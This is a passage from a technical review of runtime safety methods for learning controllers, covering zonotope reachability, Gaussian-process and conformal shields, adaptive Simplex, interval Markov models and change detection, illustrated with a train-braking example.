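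It represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and contains every point reached by adding to the centre each generator times some number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Zonotopes are convenient because multiplying one by a matrix only requires multiplying its centre and generators, and adding two only requires adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. A matrix zonotope has matrices in place of vectors.

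Let X₋ and U₋ be the recorded states and inputs, and X₊ the states that followed. The set of models is

M = (X₊ − W) [X₋; U₋]†,

where W stands for every sequence of disturbances within the limits and † is the pseudo-inverse, which gives a least-squares fit. M therefore contains the fit for every possible disturbance sequence. The prediction repeats one step,

R_{k+1} = M (R_k × U_k) + Z,

which applies every model in M to every combination of a state in R_k and an input in U_k, and adds every disturbance in Z.

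Alanwar and colleagues prove that each R_k contains the true reachable set, up to any finite horizon. The proof assumes that the plant is linear and does not change over time, that the disturbance limits are correct, and that the recorded states and inputs vary enough to determine A and B. It involves no probabilities. The recorded inputs may come from any controller, including one that was learning at the time.

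M can be much larger than necessary. In the earlier example of set-membership identification, the braking readings were 0.75, 0.95 and 0.80 m/s², with noise of at most 0.2. The formula for M allows for all three noise values being 0.2 in the same direction, so it gives a braking rate within 0.2 of the average reading of 0.83, or between 0.63 and 1.03. Only rates from 0.75 to 0.95 fit all three readings. The required distance at 20 m/s is 316 m with the first range and 267 m with the second, and further readings at full braking would never make the first range narrower than ±0.2. Alanwar and colleagues solve this with constrained matrix zonotopes, which describe exactly the models that fit the data but take more computation. Prior knowledge, such as limits on some entries of A, can be added as further constraints.

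For a nonlinear plant, the method fits a linear model around one operating point and adds a margin to cover the behaviour that the linear model doesn't capture. This requires a known limit on how quickly the plant's response can change between neighbouring states, and data dense enough that every predicted state is close to a recorded one.

The methods above use data collected beforehand. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) instead updates the set of models at every step of a single run. The set's centre moves as in recursive least squares with forgetting. Each new measurement shrinks the generators in the directions it provides information about, while the forgetting factor λ stretches them all by 1/√λ to allow for changes in the plant. To predict k steps ahead, the software adds k times the largest change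 possible in one step to account for drift.

The guarantee again covers a finite horizon, and it requires known limits on noise and drift, persistent excitation, and a starting set that contains the true model. The forgetting factor must also be small enough for the drift. At λ = 0.98, the set stretches by about 1% per step. If the train's braking rate is known to within ±0.1 m/s², this allows for a drift of about 0.001 m/s² per second. Once the range has narrowed to ±0.05, the same λ allows for only half that drift, so a fixed λ that was safe at the start may become unsafe as the estimate improves. A much smaller λ can make the estimator's covariance diverge, so Naderi and colleagues recommend the method for slowly changing plants.

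A safety layer can use either kind of set to test an action. It predicts the states that would result from taking the proposed action and then switching to the fallback, and rejects the action if any predicted set includes an unsafe state or the last one extends beyond the region where the fallback works. Naderi and colleagues mention that the earlier method has already been used to keep nonlinear control systems safe. The theorems in both papers cover only the prediction, so whoever builds the layer must supply the final region and prove that the fallback works there. Both groups tested their predicted sets in simulation and on real hardware, but these tests do not provide a violation rate for a learner.

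### Gaussian processes and a way back to safety

Many kinds of noise have no known limit, and many plants are not close to linear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the guaranteed sets with probabilities. A Gaussian process uses similar past cases to predict a quantity as a normal distribution instead of a single value. The distribution is narrow near past data and wide in situations the machine has not experienced, where predictions are least certain. The shield uses one Gaussian process for each state variable and retrains them on data from the running system.

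The method starts with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region where that controller keeps the plant indefinitely. When the learner proposes an action, the software predicts one step with that action and the following steps with the backup controller, up to a horizon N. At each step, it approximates the predicted distribution as normal and draws an ellipsoid around the likely states. It permits the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe set and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The learner trains on short simulated runs inside the Gaussian process model, where it can try unsafe actions without consequences.

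The proof is by induction. The machine starts in the invariant set, and every permitted action leaves a way back to it with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is the tolerance for that step. The total probability of failure is then at most the sum of the tolerances. If the tolerance is constant, this bound is useful only for a finite run, but it remains useful over an infinite run if the tolerance decreases quickly enough.

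Goodall gives the tolerance in the experiments as 10⁻⁵, but the published bounds match 10⁻⁴. For a 200-step task, the paper lists a guaranteed safety probability of 0.98, whereas a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would give 0.998.

A further problem is that the software sizes the ellipsoids so that a single normally distributed variable would stay inside with probability 1 − ε_t. With four state variables and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.8% of the distribution. The probability of crossing any one straight boundary at any one step is still at most 10⁻⁴, but when the safe set has several boundaries and the prediction has many steps, there are many chances of failure, and the theorem's bound covers only one per check.

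The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates are correct and that the predicted distributions are close to normal. Goodall tested the second assumption with 5,000 samples per step. Predictions for the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole, mostly passed. In the first obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed, mainly because the distributions were skewed. A sample that large can reveal small departures from normality, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ depends on the extreme tails, where small departures matter most.

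In all ten simulated tasks, the shielded learner had no violations by the end of training. The table compares it with DMPS, a shield that uses the plant's exact dynamics and ran without noise in these tests, and with PPO-Lag, a learning method that only penalizes violations. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Return with Gaussian process shield | Return with DMPS | Return with PPO-Lag | Safety probability with PPO-Lag |
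|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 0.884 |
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 | 0.811 |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 0 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0 |

These results apply only once the model is accurate. Goodall reports violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. A real machine would need a different safeguard during that period.

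The hopper result shows that the shield's performance depends heavily on the backup controller. The shield overrode the learner at every step, and the return of 1,000 was the reward for not falling during 1,000 steps. The verified invariant set was so small that the shield kept the robot from leaving it to hop. Computing such a set also requires a model of the plant. For the hopper, Goodall obtained a linear approximation from the simulator. If the plant later changes, the backup controller may no longer keep the plant in the set, even if the Gaussian processes adapt.

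### A margin from recent prediction errors

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change between episodes without the controller receiving the new values. Their model, a function encoder, splits the learning in two. Before deployment, neural networks learn a set of basis functions g₁ to g_k from a million recorded steps. During operation, the software predicts the next state as

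b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where s is the state and a is the action, and fits only the coefficients b₁ to b_k by least squares. This takes little data because k is small, and the learner receives the coefficients as inputs so that its policy can adapt too. The prediction is accurate only if some combination of the basis functions describes the current plant.

Conformal prediction then sets a margin for the next prediction. Given t past errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin Γ is the ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest error. With 99 errors and δ = 0.02, this is the 98th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, the probability that it is within the margin is at least 98%. The errors can have any distribution, but a very small failure probability requires many past errors. One in a million requires about a million, which would take more than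 11 days to collect at one reading per second.

Every rank is equally likely only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A learner that keeps changing its policy breaks this assumption, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as errors arrive to aim for the right frequency of misses over time.

The shield first measures how far the robot is from violating a constraint, for example its distance from an obstacle. If one step cannot cause a violation, the policy acts freely. Otherwise the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and subtracts a margin based on Γ. It picks at random from the best actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest score.

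Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead and do not require the last predicted state to have a proven fallback. In the train example, a one-step check of the distance to the limit would allow the train to coast at 20 m/s until the limit was about a second away. Engineers would have to include the stopping distance in the measure.

The guarantee limits the long-run proportion of steps with a violation to δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how often the shield has no safe action to choose. If ε̄ = 1, the bound is a trivial 100%. If a safe action is always among the samples, the bound is δ, which the experiments set to 2%. For a train with one-second cycles, that would permit nearly half an hour of violations a day. The theorem does not limit how serious the violations are, and it assumes that the adaptive margin keeps its stated accuracy as conditions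 change.

The experiments used two simulated robots, each with four tasks, such as reaching a goal without hitting obstacles. Kwon and colleagues tested with parameter values outside the training range and with added obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions, and compared this combination with six other safe-learning algorithms, which received the true parameters. According to the plots, the combination had a consistently better balance of return and violation rate over three training runs of each method. The shield and the training method each reduced violations when used alone, but the combination reduced them more.

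### Enlarging the proved region

Both of these shields allow some probability of failure so that the model can learn. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a Simplex architecture that keeps the plant model fixed and learns in which states the fallback controller is provably safe. The paper extends a 2023 conference version.

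Engineers provide a model of the plant, a simple baseline controller and a specification. Before deployment, a program starts from a small set of states and computes all the states the plant can reach from them under the baseline controller, until it finds no new ones. If none violates the specification, they form the recoverable region. This first region is usually too small, because over-approximating the reachable states makes it hard to prove that a larger region is recoverable.

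During operation, the software predicts one cycle with the learner's action. If every resulting state is in the region, the action goes ahead. If not, the software tries to enlarge the region:

1. It draws a box around the new states, so that a successful proof will cover nearby states too.
2. It predicts the baseline controller's behaviour from that box, cycle by cycle.
3. If a predicted set includes a violation, or the software reaches its limit on the number of cycles, it rejects the action and the baseline controller takes over.
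4. If the prediction re-enters the known region, or settles into a new set that it never leaves, the software adds all the states along the way.

Suppose engineers have proved that full braking stops a train in time, but only for the region of states where its speed is 20 m/s or less and it has at least 600 m of free track. The learner proposes an action that would leave 590 m. The software predicts full braking from a box of states around this one and finds that the train stops in time even with the weakest possible brakes, so it adds the box to the region and permits the action. On later trips, it permits the same action without a new proof.

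The guarantee holds at all times and for any learner, because the region depends only on the plant model and the baseline controller. It covers deadlines, such as refilling a tank within 30 time units, as well as invariants. The main assumption is that the model includes everything the real plant can do. Maderbacher and colleagues do not update the model, but their method could work with one whose bounds only tighten, since a proof for a range of plants also holds for any narrower range within it. If the bounds had to widen because the brakes had weakened, the software would have to recheck the whole region.

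The baseline controller may behave badly in states where a better controller would be safe. In that case, a repair step searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back to the region, proves the sequence safe, and adds it to the controller.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the architecture on two connected water tanks and on a simulated racing car at the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap on the circuits needed many new proofs, but the number then settled at about 40 per lap. Larger boxes needed fewer proofs but led to more interventions by the baseline controller, because they are harder to prove safe. Over 15,000 cycles without an initial region, the smallest boxes led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 interventions, while boxes four times as wide led to 803 proofs and 268 interventions.

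The racing car is an easier case than the train. Its model allows instant changes of speed, so the baseline controller can always stop it immediately. Because the simulated plant matched the model, safety followed from the proof, and the tests measured how often the learner kept control.

### How long the checks take

A check has to finish before the machine needs its next command. Feng and colleagues' shields took at most 2.4 milliseconds per step, but predicting ahead can take much longer.

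| Check | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Goodall: cart-pole, 5 steps ahead | 0.75 s |
| Goodall: cart-pole, 40 steps ahead | 2.8 s |
| Goodall: cart-pole, 100 steps ahead | 6.5 s |
| Kwon and colleagues: largest increase per 1,000-step episode | 1.8 s |
| Maderbacher and colleagues: racing car, test against the known region | about 10 ms |
| Maderbacher and colleagues: racing car, proof to enlarge the region | under 1 s |

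Goodall's times are for a model with 1,000 stored data points. At that speed, the 40-second prediction in the train example would arrive almost two cycles late, after the train had travelled 56 m. Simulating many random futures instead is even slower. Simulating 40 steps with 5,000 samples took 47 seconds, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would require about 46,000 samples.

Kwon and colleagues' shield adds less than 2 milliseconds per step on average because it predicts only a step or two ahead and runs the full check on 7% to 29% of steps. It also saves time by skipping the long prediction that would lead to a proven fallback.

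For zonotopes, the amount of computation depends on the number of generators, which multiplies at every step. With 100 recorded steps and two disturbance generators, the set of models for a two-variable plant such as the train has 200 generators. If the starting state and the command are both uncertain, the predicted set has about 800 generators after one step and 160,000 after two. The software therefore has to replace each predicted set with a simpler, slightly larger one, which makes the check more cautious.

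Adaptive Simplex can run its slowest computations outside the control loop. For the racing car, computing the initial region took 20 minutes, and simulating ten laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend doing repairs in a simulator before deployment. If a proof that takes less than a second is still too slow for the control cycle, the baseline controller can act while the proof runs in the background, and the learner can use the enlarged region the next time that region is needed.

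## Repeating probabilistic model checking as a Markov model is updated

Probabilistic model checking uses a model with finitely many states to calculate how likely a plant is to reach an unsafe state. Engineers need this probability when an unsafe state is always possible, because checking only whether the plant could reach one is then of little use. On a wet day, for example, a train's wheels may slip on one approach to a station and grip on the next, even if the controller sends the same commands, so engineers need to know how likely the train is to overrun. Software can repeat the calculation during operation as new data change the model.

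### The probability of reaching a bad state

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the controller's action. A crude MDP of the train has four states, two of which end the run:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Room to spare | Brake | Stopped (0.95), short of room (0.05) |
| Room to spare | Coast | Short of room (1) |
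| Short of room | Emergency brake | Stopped (0.98), past the limit (0.02) |

A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can calculate the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the controller always picks the safest action. A common method is value iteration. It stores a number p(s) for each state s, starting with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly applies

p(s) ← min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′),

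where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states.

The first round gives "short of room" a value of 0.02. The second raises the value of "room to spare" from 0 to 0.001, because braking leads to an overrun with probability 0.05 × 0.02, compared with 0.02 for coasting. Software that stops too early therefore underestimates the danger. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants of value iteration that deal with accuracy problems.

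A probabilistic shield blocks every action whose probability of leading to a bad state exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the train may brake but not coast. If every action exceeds the threshold, as when the train is short of room, the shield can apply the least dangerous one. The threshold limits the danger of each decision but not of the whole run, because each probability is calculated as if the safest actions will follow. A learner that always takes the riskiest permitted action can therefore have a probability of reaching a bad state that exceeds the threshold.

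The model checker can also calculate the probability of an overrun under the learner's current policy, because fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Like any proof about a single policy, this result no longer applies once the policy is updated.

### Solving the model again during operation

In 2012, Calinescu, Ghezzi, Kwiatkowska and Mirandola proposed doing this kind of analysis during the operation of self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration when conditions change. In their approach, called runtime quantitative verification, the software monitors the running system, updates the probabilities in a model and checks the requirements again.

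The software estimates the train's probabilities by counting outcomes. If the train has braked 10,000 times with room to spare and its wheels slipped in 500 of those cases, the estimated probability of slipping is 0.05. The software puts the new estimates into the MDP, repeats value iteration and replaces the shield's list of permitted actions. Between updates, the shield only has to look up the current state in that list.

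Two overruns in 100 emergency stops give the same estimate as 200 in 10,000, although the second is far more reliable. An interval MDP therefore replaces each probability with a range. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for N independent trials and an allowed error probability γ:

margin = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) ).

At 99% confidence (γ = 0.01), the margin for 100 trials is 0.163, so the true probability of an overrun could be as high as 0.183. For 10,000 trials, the margin is 0.016 and the upper limit is 0.036.

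Value iteration then has to assume the worst probabilities within the ranges:

p(s) ← min over actions a of [ max over permitted P of Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′) ].

Suilen and colleagues give the equation for maximising a reward, where the worst case is a minimum. For danger, the two swap places.

To find the inner maximum, the software gives every outcome its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their upper limits. For example, an action might have three outcomes: past the limit (0.001 to 0.01), short of room (0.02 to 0.08) and stopped (0.90 to 0.97). The lowest values add up to 0.921, which leaves 0.079. The software adds 0.009 to the first outcome and 0.06 to the second, which brings both to their upper limits, and adds the last 0.01 to "stopped".

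The procedure is fast because it treats each state and action separately, but this can make the result too pessimistic. For example, a slippery rail affects both normal and emergency braking, but the calculation may combine bad values for the two that no single rail condition would produce together. Describing such links exactly makes the problem NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Another advantage of treating the ranges separately is that, according to Suilen and colleagues, the worst case is the same whether the true probabilities are fixed or vary within their ranges at every step.

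### What the intervals mean for rare failures

With the data above, the probability of slipping is at most 0.066, and the probability that an emergency stop fails is at most 0.183. The worst-case probability that braking leads to an overrun is therefore 0.012. This exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so even braking fails the test, although the simple estimate is 0.001. With 10,000 emergency stops instead of 100, the worst-case probability drops to 0.0024 and braking passes.

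Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose for rare events because it uses the same margin for a probability of 0.02 as for one of 0.5. An exact binomial interval lowers the upper limit for two failures in 100 trials from 0.18 to about 0.09. Even so, showing at 99% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a million takes 4.6 million trials without a failure, compared with more than 2.6 trillion using Hoeffding's inequality.

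These trials also have to take place in the state whose probabilities are being estimated. A good shield keeps the train from running short of room to stop, so the software collects the least data about the situation where the probabilities matter most. If the train makes one emergency stop a month, 100 trials take more than eight years.

Each interval also has a chance of being wrong, so for all of them to hold at once, the software has to divide the allowed error probability among them. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses a test model with 1,450 transitions. Dividing a total error probability of 1% among these transitions widens the margin after 100 trials of an action from 0.16 to 0.25. The paper's printed formula divides the margin itself by the number of transitions, which would reduce it to about 0.0001 and make large models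 seem more certain than small ones. Software that solves the model repeatedly also needs intervals that hold at all times, like the confidence sets for least squares.

### A shield that updates itself at a junction

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built a shield that learns during operation and tested it on simulated traffic lights. The state is the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's latest command.

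Their shield minimises a long-run average cost that combines the difference between the queues in the two directions with a fixed penalty for overriding the controller. This suits traffic flow, but it does not limit the probability of a bad state such as an accident. The model also treats the controller's behaviour as random, so a learner that changes its policy would change the model's probabilities.

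For each state and action, the software keeps a weight for every possible next state. After each observation, it multiplies these weights by a forgetting factor λ and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. Each next state's estimated probability is its share of the total weight. In an example with 162 possible next states, all weights start at 1 and λ is 0.9. One observation raises the estimated probability of the observed state from about 0.006 to 0.013.

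The main experiments used λ = 0.3, which gives a memory of only about 1.5 observations. Once the starting weights have faded, any outcome that just occurred gets an estimated probability of at least 0.7. This was adequate for the simulated traffic, and other values of λ made little difference, but an estimate with such a short memory could not be used to show that a failure is rare.

In the first test, 1.5 cars per second arrived at a junction whose controller switched direction every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, the share of cars on one road rose to 65%. The software rebuilt its model and shield every 500 seconds, starting at 1,000 seconds. According to Pranger and colleagues, the shields reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the controller alone. Results were similar in a second test, which simulated a blocked highway in Helsinki with shields at six junctions.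 Neither test used a reinforcement learner, although the method would work with one.

The shields with the highest penalty for overriding reacted late because the model initially capped queue lengths at three cars. A difference of 12 cars therefore counted as at most three, which was too small to justify an intervention. The software raised this cap whenever it observed longer queues, and the shields then began to intervene.

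### Intervals that can recover from a bad estimate

Suilen, Parker and colleagues' method can give a policy and a worst-case value for its performance at any point in learning. It solves an interval MDP, collects more runs, updates the intervals and solves the MDP again. Engineers have to specify in advance which transitions are possible, and the method learns only their probabilities. If they leave out a transition, such as complete brake failure, its probability stays at 0.

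Besides Hoeffding intervals, the method offers linearly updating intervals, which treat the starting range as if it came from a small number of earlier trials. In the experiments the range was 0.0001 to 0.9999 and the number was 5 to 10. As long as the data agree with the current range, each new limit is

(10 × old limit + number of times the outcome occurred) / (10 + N).

Two overruns in 100 emergency stops then give a range of 0.018 to 0.109. If the data fall outside the range, the software uses 5 instead of 10, which moves the limits further towards the data. After each update, it adds the number of new trials to both numbers.

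These intervals have no stated confidence level, and they become too narrow with more data because their width shrinks as 1/N, while the random error in the estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. If the true probability is 0.02, the upper limit after 10,000 trials is too low about one time in four. A shield should not treat the upper limit as a safety bound, even though the intervals converge to the true probabilities in the long run.

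Suilen, Parker and colleagues compared four learning methods on six simulated tasks, including aircraft collision avoidance, a robot on a slippery grid and a betting game, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Linearly updating intervals led to the best policy soonest on every task. On a chain of 30 states, these intervals and the Hoeffding intervals recovered from early bad estimates after about 100 runs, while UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, needed more than 100,000. Policies based on single estimated probabilities often did worse than their models predicted, while the interval methods' predictions were usually cautious. The paper reports no computing times.

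The method can also adapt to a changed plant if the software caps the weight of old data. When the experimenters swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through, only the capped intervals, of the methods tested, led to the best policy both before and after the change.

However, the method explores by following the policy that looks best under the most favourable probabilities. On a real train, this could mean coasting because the data have not yet shown it to be dangerous. Engineers would need a simulator or a separate shield to collect the data safely.

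### Monitors for a plant whose state is hidden

Sensors often reveal only part of the plant's state. In a hidden Markov model, the system moves randomly between states and the monitor receives only observations, from which it has to infer how likely the system is to be in danger.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor recognises a dry road but cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. The probability that the car has left the road is 0.10 after the readings "dry, icy" and 0.59 after "dry, icy, icy". For an alarm threshold of 0.25 and up to three readings, a monitor that raises the alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct.

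Their method builds such a monitor before deployment from a known model. The monitor is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them with each reading, so it needs very little computation while running. A learning algorithm proposes an automaton, and a verifier searches all observation sequences up to a chosen length for a missed or false alarm. The verifier returns any error to the learning algorithm, which proposes a new automaton.

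Because the model is known, the method needs no recorded data, but verification can take a long time. For one model with 132 states, checking about 10²² sequences of up to 10 readings for missed alarms took 6 seconds. For another with 397 states, a single check took 82 minutes. Longer sequences can slow verification even when the model is tiny. Checking a car model with three states took at most a second for 10 readings but 21 minutes for 25. Testing with random sequences is not a full substitute for verification, since 6 of 38 monitors missed alarms when van der Maas and Junges replaced the verifier with up to 100,000 random samples.

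Engineers may not know the model's probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn them from simulated runs, also before deployment. During learning, the software can access the true states as well as the observations. It updates a range for each transition probability with an adapted version of the linearly updating intervals. The finished monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges gives for the observations so far.

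To reduce the data it needs, the software looks for observation sequences where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and runs more simulations of similar situations. It stops learning when the average gap is small enough. This targeted sampling produced an equally good monitor with about two-thirds of the data for a simplified model of two robots avoiding each other, but it made little difference for an aircraft landing task.

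Using probability intervals instead of single probabilities made the monitors safer. In a version of the robot task with 1,001 states, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. A theorem guarantees that the interval monitor does not underestimate the risk, but it applies only if the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, which the linearly updating intervals method does not guarantee.

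The extra caution takes more computing time. For a version of the robot task with 2,161 states, Skurka and colleagues report these approximate times:

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model, targeted sampling | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Single-probability model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression, without a model | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

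All these monitors would be fast enough for a train with one-second cycles. But a hidden Markov model has no actions, so its probabilities combine the behaviour of the plant and the controller. If the controller keeps learning, a monitor built beforehand gradually becomes outdated even if the plant never changes. Keeping it current would mean repeating the learning after policy updates, and also the verification if the monitor is a verified one.

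### Dividing a continuous plant into states

The number of states grows quickly with the level of detail. In Pranger and colleagues' traffic model, each of the four queues can have any length up to the cut-off, and the controller's command can have two values. The state counts below follow from this, and the times are for computing one new shield:

| Queue cut-off | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cars | 1,250 | 0.06 s |
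| 10 cars | 29,282 | 0.22 s |
| 20 cars | 388,962 | 3.0 s |
| 30 cars | 1,847,042 | 15.5 s |

Fifteen seconds is acceptable when the shield changes every 500 seconds, but a train moving at 20 m/s travels 300 m in those 15 seconds. Learning interval models reaches its limits much sooner. Skurka and colleagues' largest task, an aircraft landing model with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours on 16 processor cores. A version with 10,760 states finished, but none of its monitors came close to the correct risk estimates.

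The amount of data needed is an even tighter limit. Dividing 1,000 m of track into steps of 1 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into steps of 0.1 m/s gives 300,000 states. Transitions are counted separately in each state, so trying three actions 100 times in each would take almost three years at one trial per second, and the margin on each probability would still be 0.16. Recursive least squares needs only about 100 readings to get a useful bound on the braking rate, because the same gain and bias apply at every position and speed.

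Dividing the plant into cells also hides differences between states in the same cell. One cell might cover trains that are 260 to 270 m from the limit and travelling at 20 to 21 m/s. With full braking at 0.8 m/s², a train at 20 m/s stops within 250 m, while one at 21 m/s needs 276 m and overruns. The proportion that overrun depends on where in the cell the trains usually are, which depends on the policy. If the learner starts to approach slightly faster, the cell's overrun probability rises although the plant has not changed, and the old counts become misleading.

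A more careful model uses a probability range wide enough to cover every point in the cell. Suilen, Badings and colleagues describe this use of interval MDPs, where a guarantee for the finite model can carry over to the continuous plant. In this example, however, the probability of an overrun ranges from 0 to 1 within the cell, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. Halving the step size in both position and speed reduces the area affected but produces four times as many cells. With the same amount of data, each cell has a quarter of the trials, and its statistical margin doubles.

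Leaving out a relevant variable causes a similar problem. Skurka and colleagues repeated some tests without giving the learner all the system's variables. The intervals were then no longer guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities. In a test based on the game snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for a substantial number of sequences. A train model that left out brake temperature could fail in the same way.

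## Detecting a changed plant or a failing learner, and falling back

A shield that tightens its bounds from data assumes that the plant has not changed since the data was collected. Suppose the train is 300 m from the limit at 20 m/s, and measurements on dry track have narrowed the gain to between 0.75 and 0.85 and the bias to at most 0.05 m/s². Full braking then gives at least 0.70 m/s², so the shield allows 286 m for stopping. Coasting for another second would leave only 280 m, so the shield commands full braking. On dry track, the train would stop with 50 m to spare.

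Just then the train runs onto wet rails, and the gain drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Stopping now takes 20²/(2 × 0.6) = 333 m. The train passes the limit at 6.3 m/s and stops 33 m beyond it. Detecting the change immediately would not help, because the brakes are already fully on.

### The margin that learning uses up

The engineers' original bounds covered this wet rail. They guaranteed only 0.4 m/s² of braking, so the shield would have started braking at 500 m and the train would have stopped with 167 m to spare. That margin protected the train against both uncertainty about the gain and changes in it. Measuring the gain makes the first protection unnecessary, but tightening the bounds removes both.

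Engineers can keep some of the protection by assuming a limit on how fast the brakes can weaken. If the guaranteed braking rate can fall by at most 0.001 m/s² each second, allowing for this during the stop raises the required distance only from 286 to 290 m. But a drop of 0.2 m/s² would then take 200 seconds, so the assumption rules out a sudden wet patch. A limit of 0.02 m/s² per second allows the same drop in ten seconds and raises the distance to 405 m, provided that the rate never falls below the original 0.4 m/s². The guaranteed rate must also be lowered as time passes between measurements. With the 0.02 limit, it returns to 0.4 m/s² after 15 seconds without braking, and the shield requires 500 m again.

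Software can't wait for signs of trouble before loosening a bound, because loosening it can make the invariant false. If the guaranteed rate fell from 0.70 to 0.55 while the train was 300 m from the limit, the required distance would jump to 364 m, more than the train has left, so the shield has to reserve the distance beforehand. To cover a sudden drop in the gain to 0.6, with a bias of up to 0.05, the shield would have to keep 364 m free on every approach, 78 m more than the learned bounds require.

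### Residuals, thresholds and delay

Detection can still protect the next approach, or the current one if enough track remains. It starts from the residual, which is the measured response minus the model's prediction. At full braking, the dry-rail model predicts −0.8 m/s². On the wet rail the readings average −0.6 m/s², so the average residual rises from 0 to 0.2 m/s². The noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s².

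The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. A low threshold causes frequent false alarms, and a high one can miss the change for minutes. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, instead adds up the evidence from successive readings:

S ← max(0, S + r − k), with an alarm when S > h.

Here r is the residual, and k is an allowance that makes S drift back to zero while the plant is normal. A common choice for k is half the shift that the test should detect, which gives k = 0.1 here. If the first residuals after the change are 0.15, 0.25, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, S rises to 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.65. With h = 0.6, the alarm comes at the sixth reading, although none of the six residuals is unusual enough to raise an alarm on its own.

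The following averages assume one reading per second at full braking. The CUSUM figures use a standard approximation.

| Test | Time between false alarms | Delay after the gain drops to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One residual above 0.3 | 12 minutes | 6 s |
| One residual above 0.475 | 11 days | 336 s |
| CUSUM, h = 0.4 | 4 hours | 5 s |
| CUSUM, h = 0.6 | 10 days | 7 s |

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 makes false alarms more than fifty times rarer and adds only two seconds of delay. At a similar false-alarm rate, the single-reading test has a delay of more than five minutes.

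These delays get much longer when the train brakes gently. At half braking, the same drop in gain changes the acceleration by only 0.1 m/s². A CUSUM tuned to that shift, with the same rate of false alarms as the last row, takes about 24 seconds to detect it. A train that enters the wet stretch at 20 m/s travels almost 400 m in that time. While the train coasts, the residual contains no information about the brakes.

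### Change points in a Markov model

In a Markov model, a change in the plant shows up as a change in how often something happens, such as wheels slipping on the approach to a station. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, developed a detector for models whose transition probabilities are ranges. As with linearly updating intervals, each probability has a starting range that counts as some number of earlier observations. The software then works in four steps:

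1. After each observation, it updates the range for the probability.
2. It checks whether the range has become wider. The range normally narrows, but it widens when the observed frequency leaves the starting range, and this triggers a closer analysis.
3. It calculates how well each possible time of change explains the data, using the observed frequencies before and after that time. It then draws random samples from the resulting distribution and takes their average as the estimated time.
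4. It restarts the estimator from that time with new starting ranges and corrects the estimates made since the change.

Checking the width takes almost no computation. The full analysis took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds in the reported tests.

In the main experiments, the starting range was 0.2 to 0.4 and the true probability began at 0.3. Zhao and colleagues report one simulated sequence for each pattern of change:

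| Change in probability | Observation at which it changed | Observation that triggered the alarm | Estimated time of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 500 | none | none |
| 0.3 to 0.7 and back | 500 and 600 | none | none |

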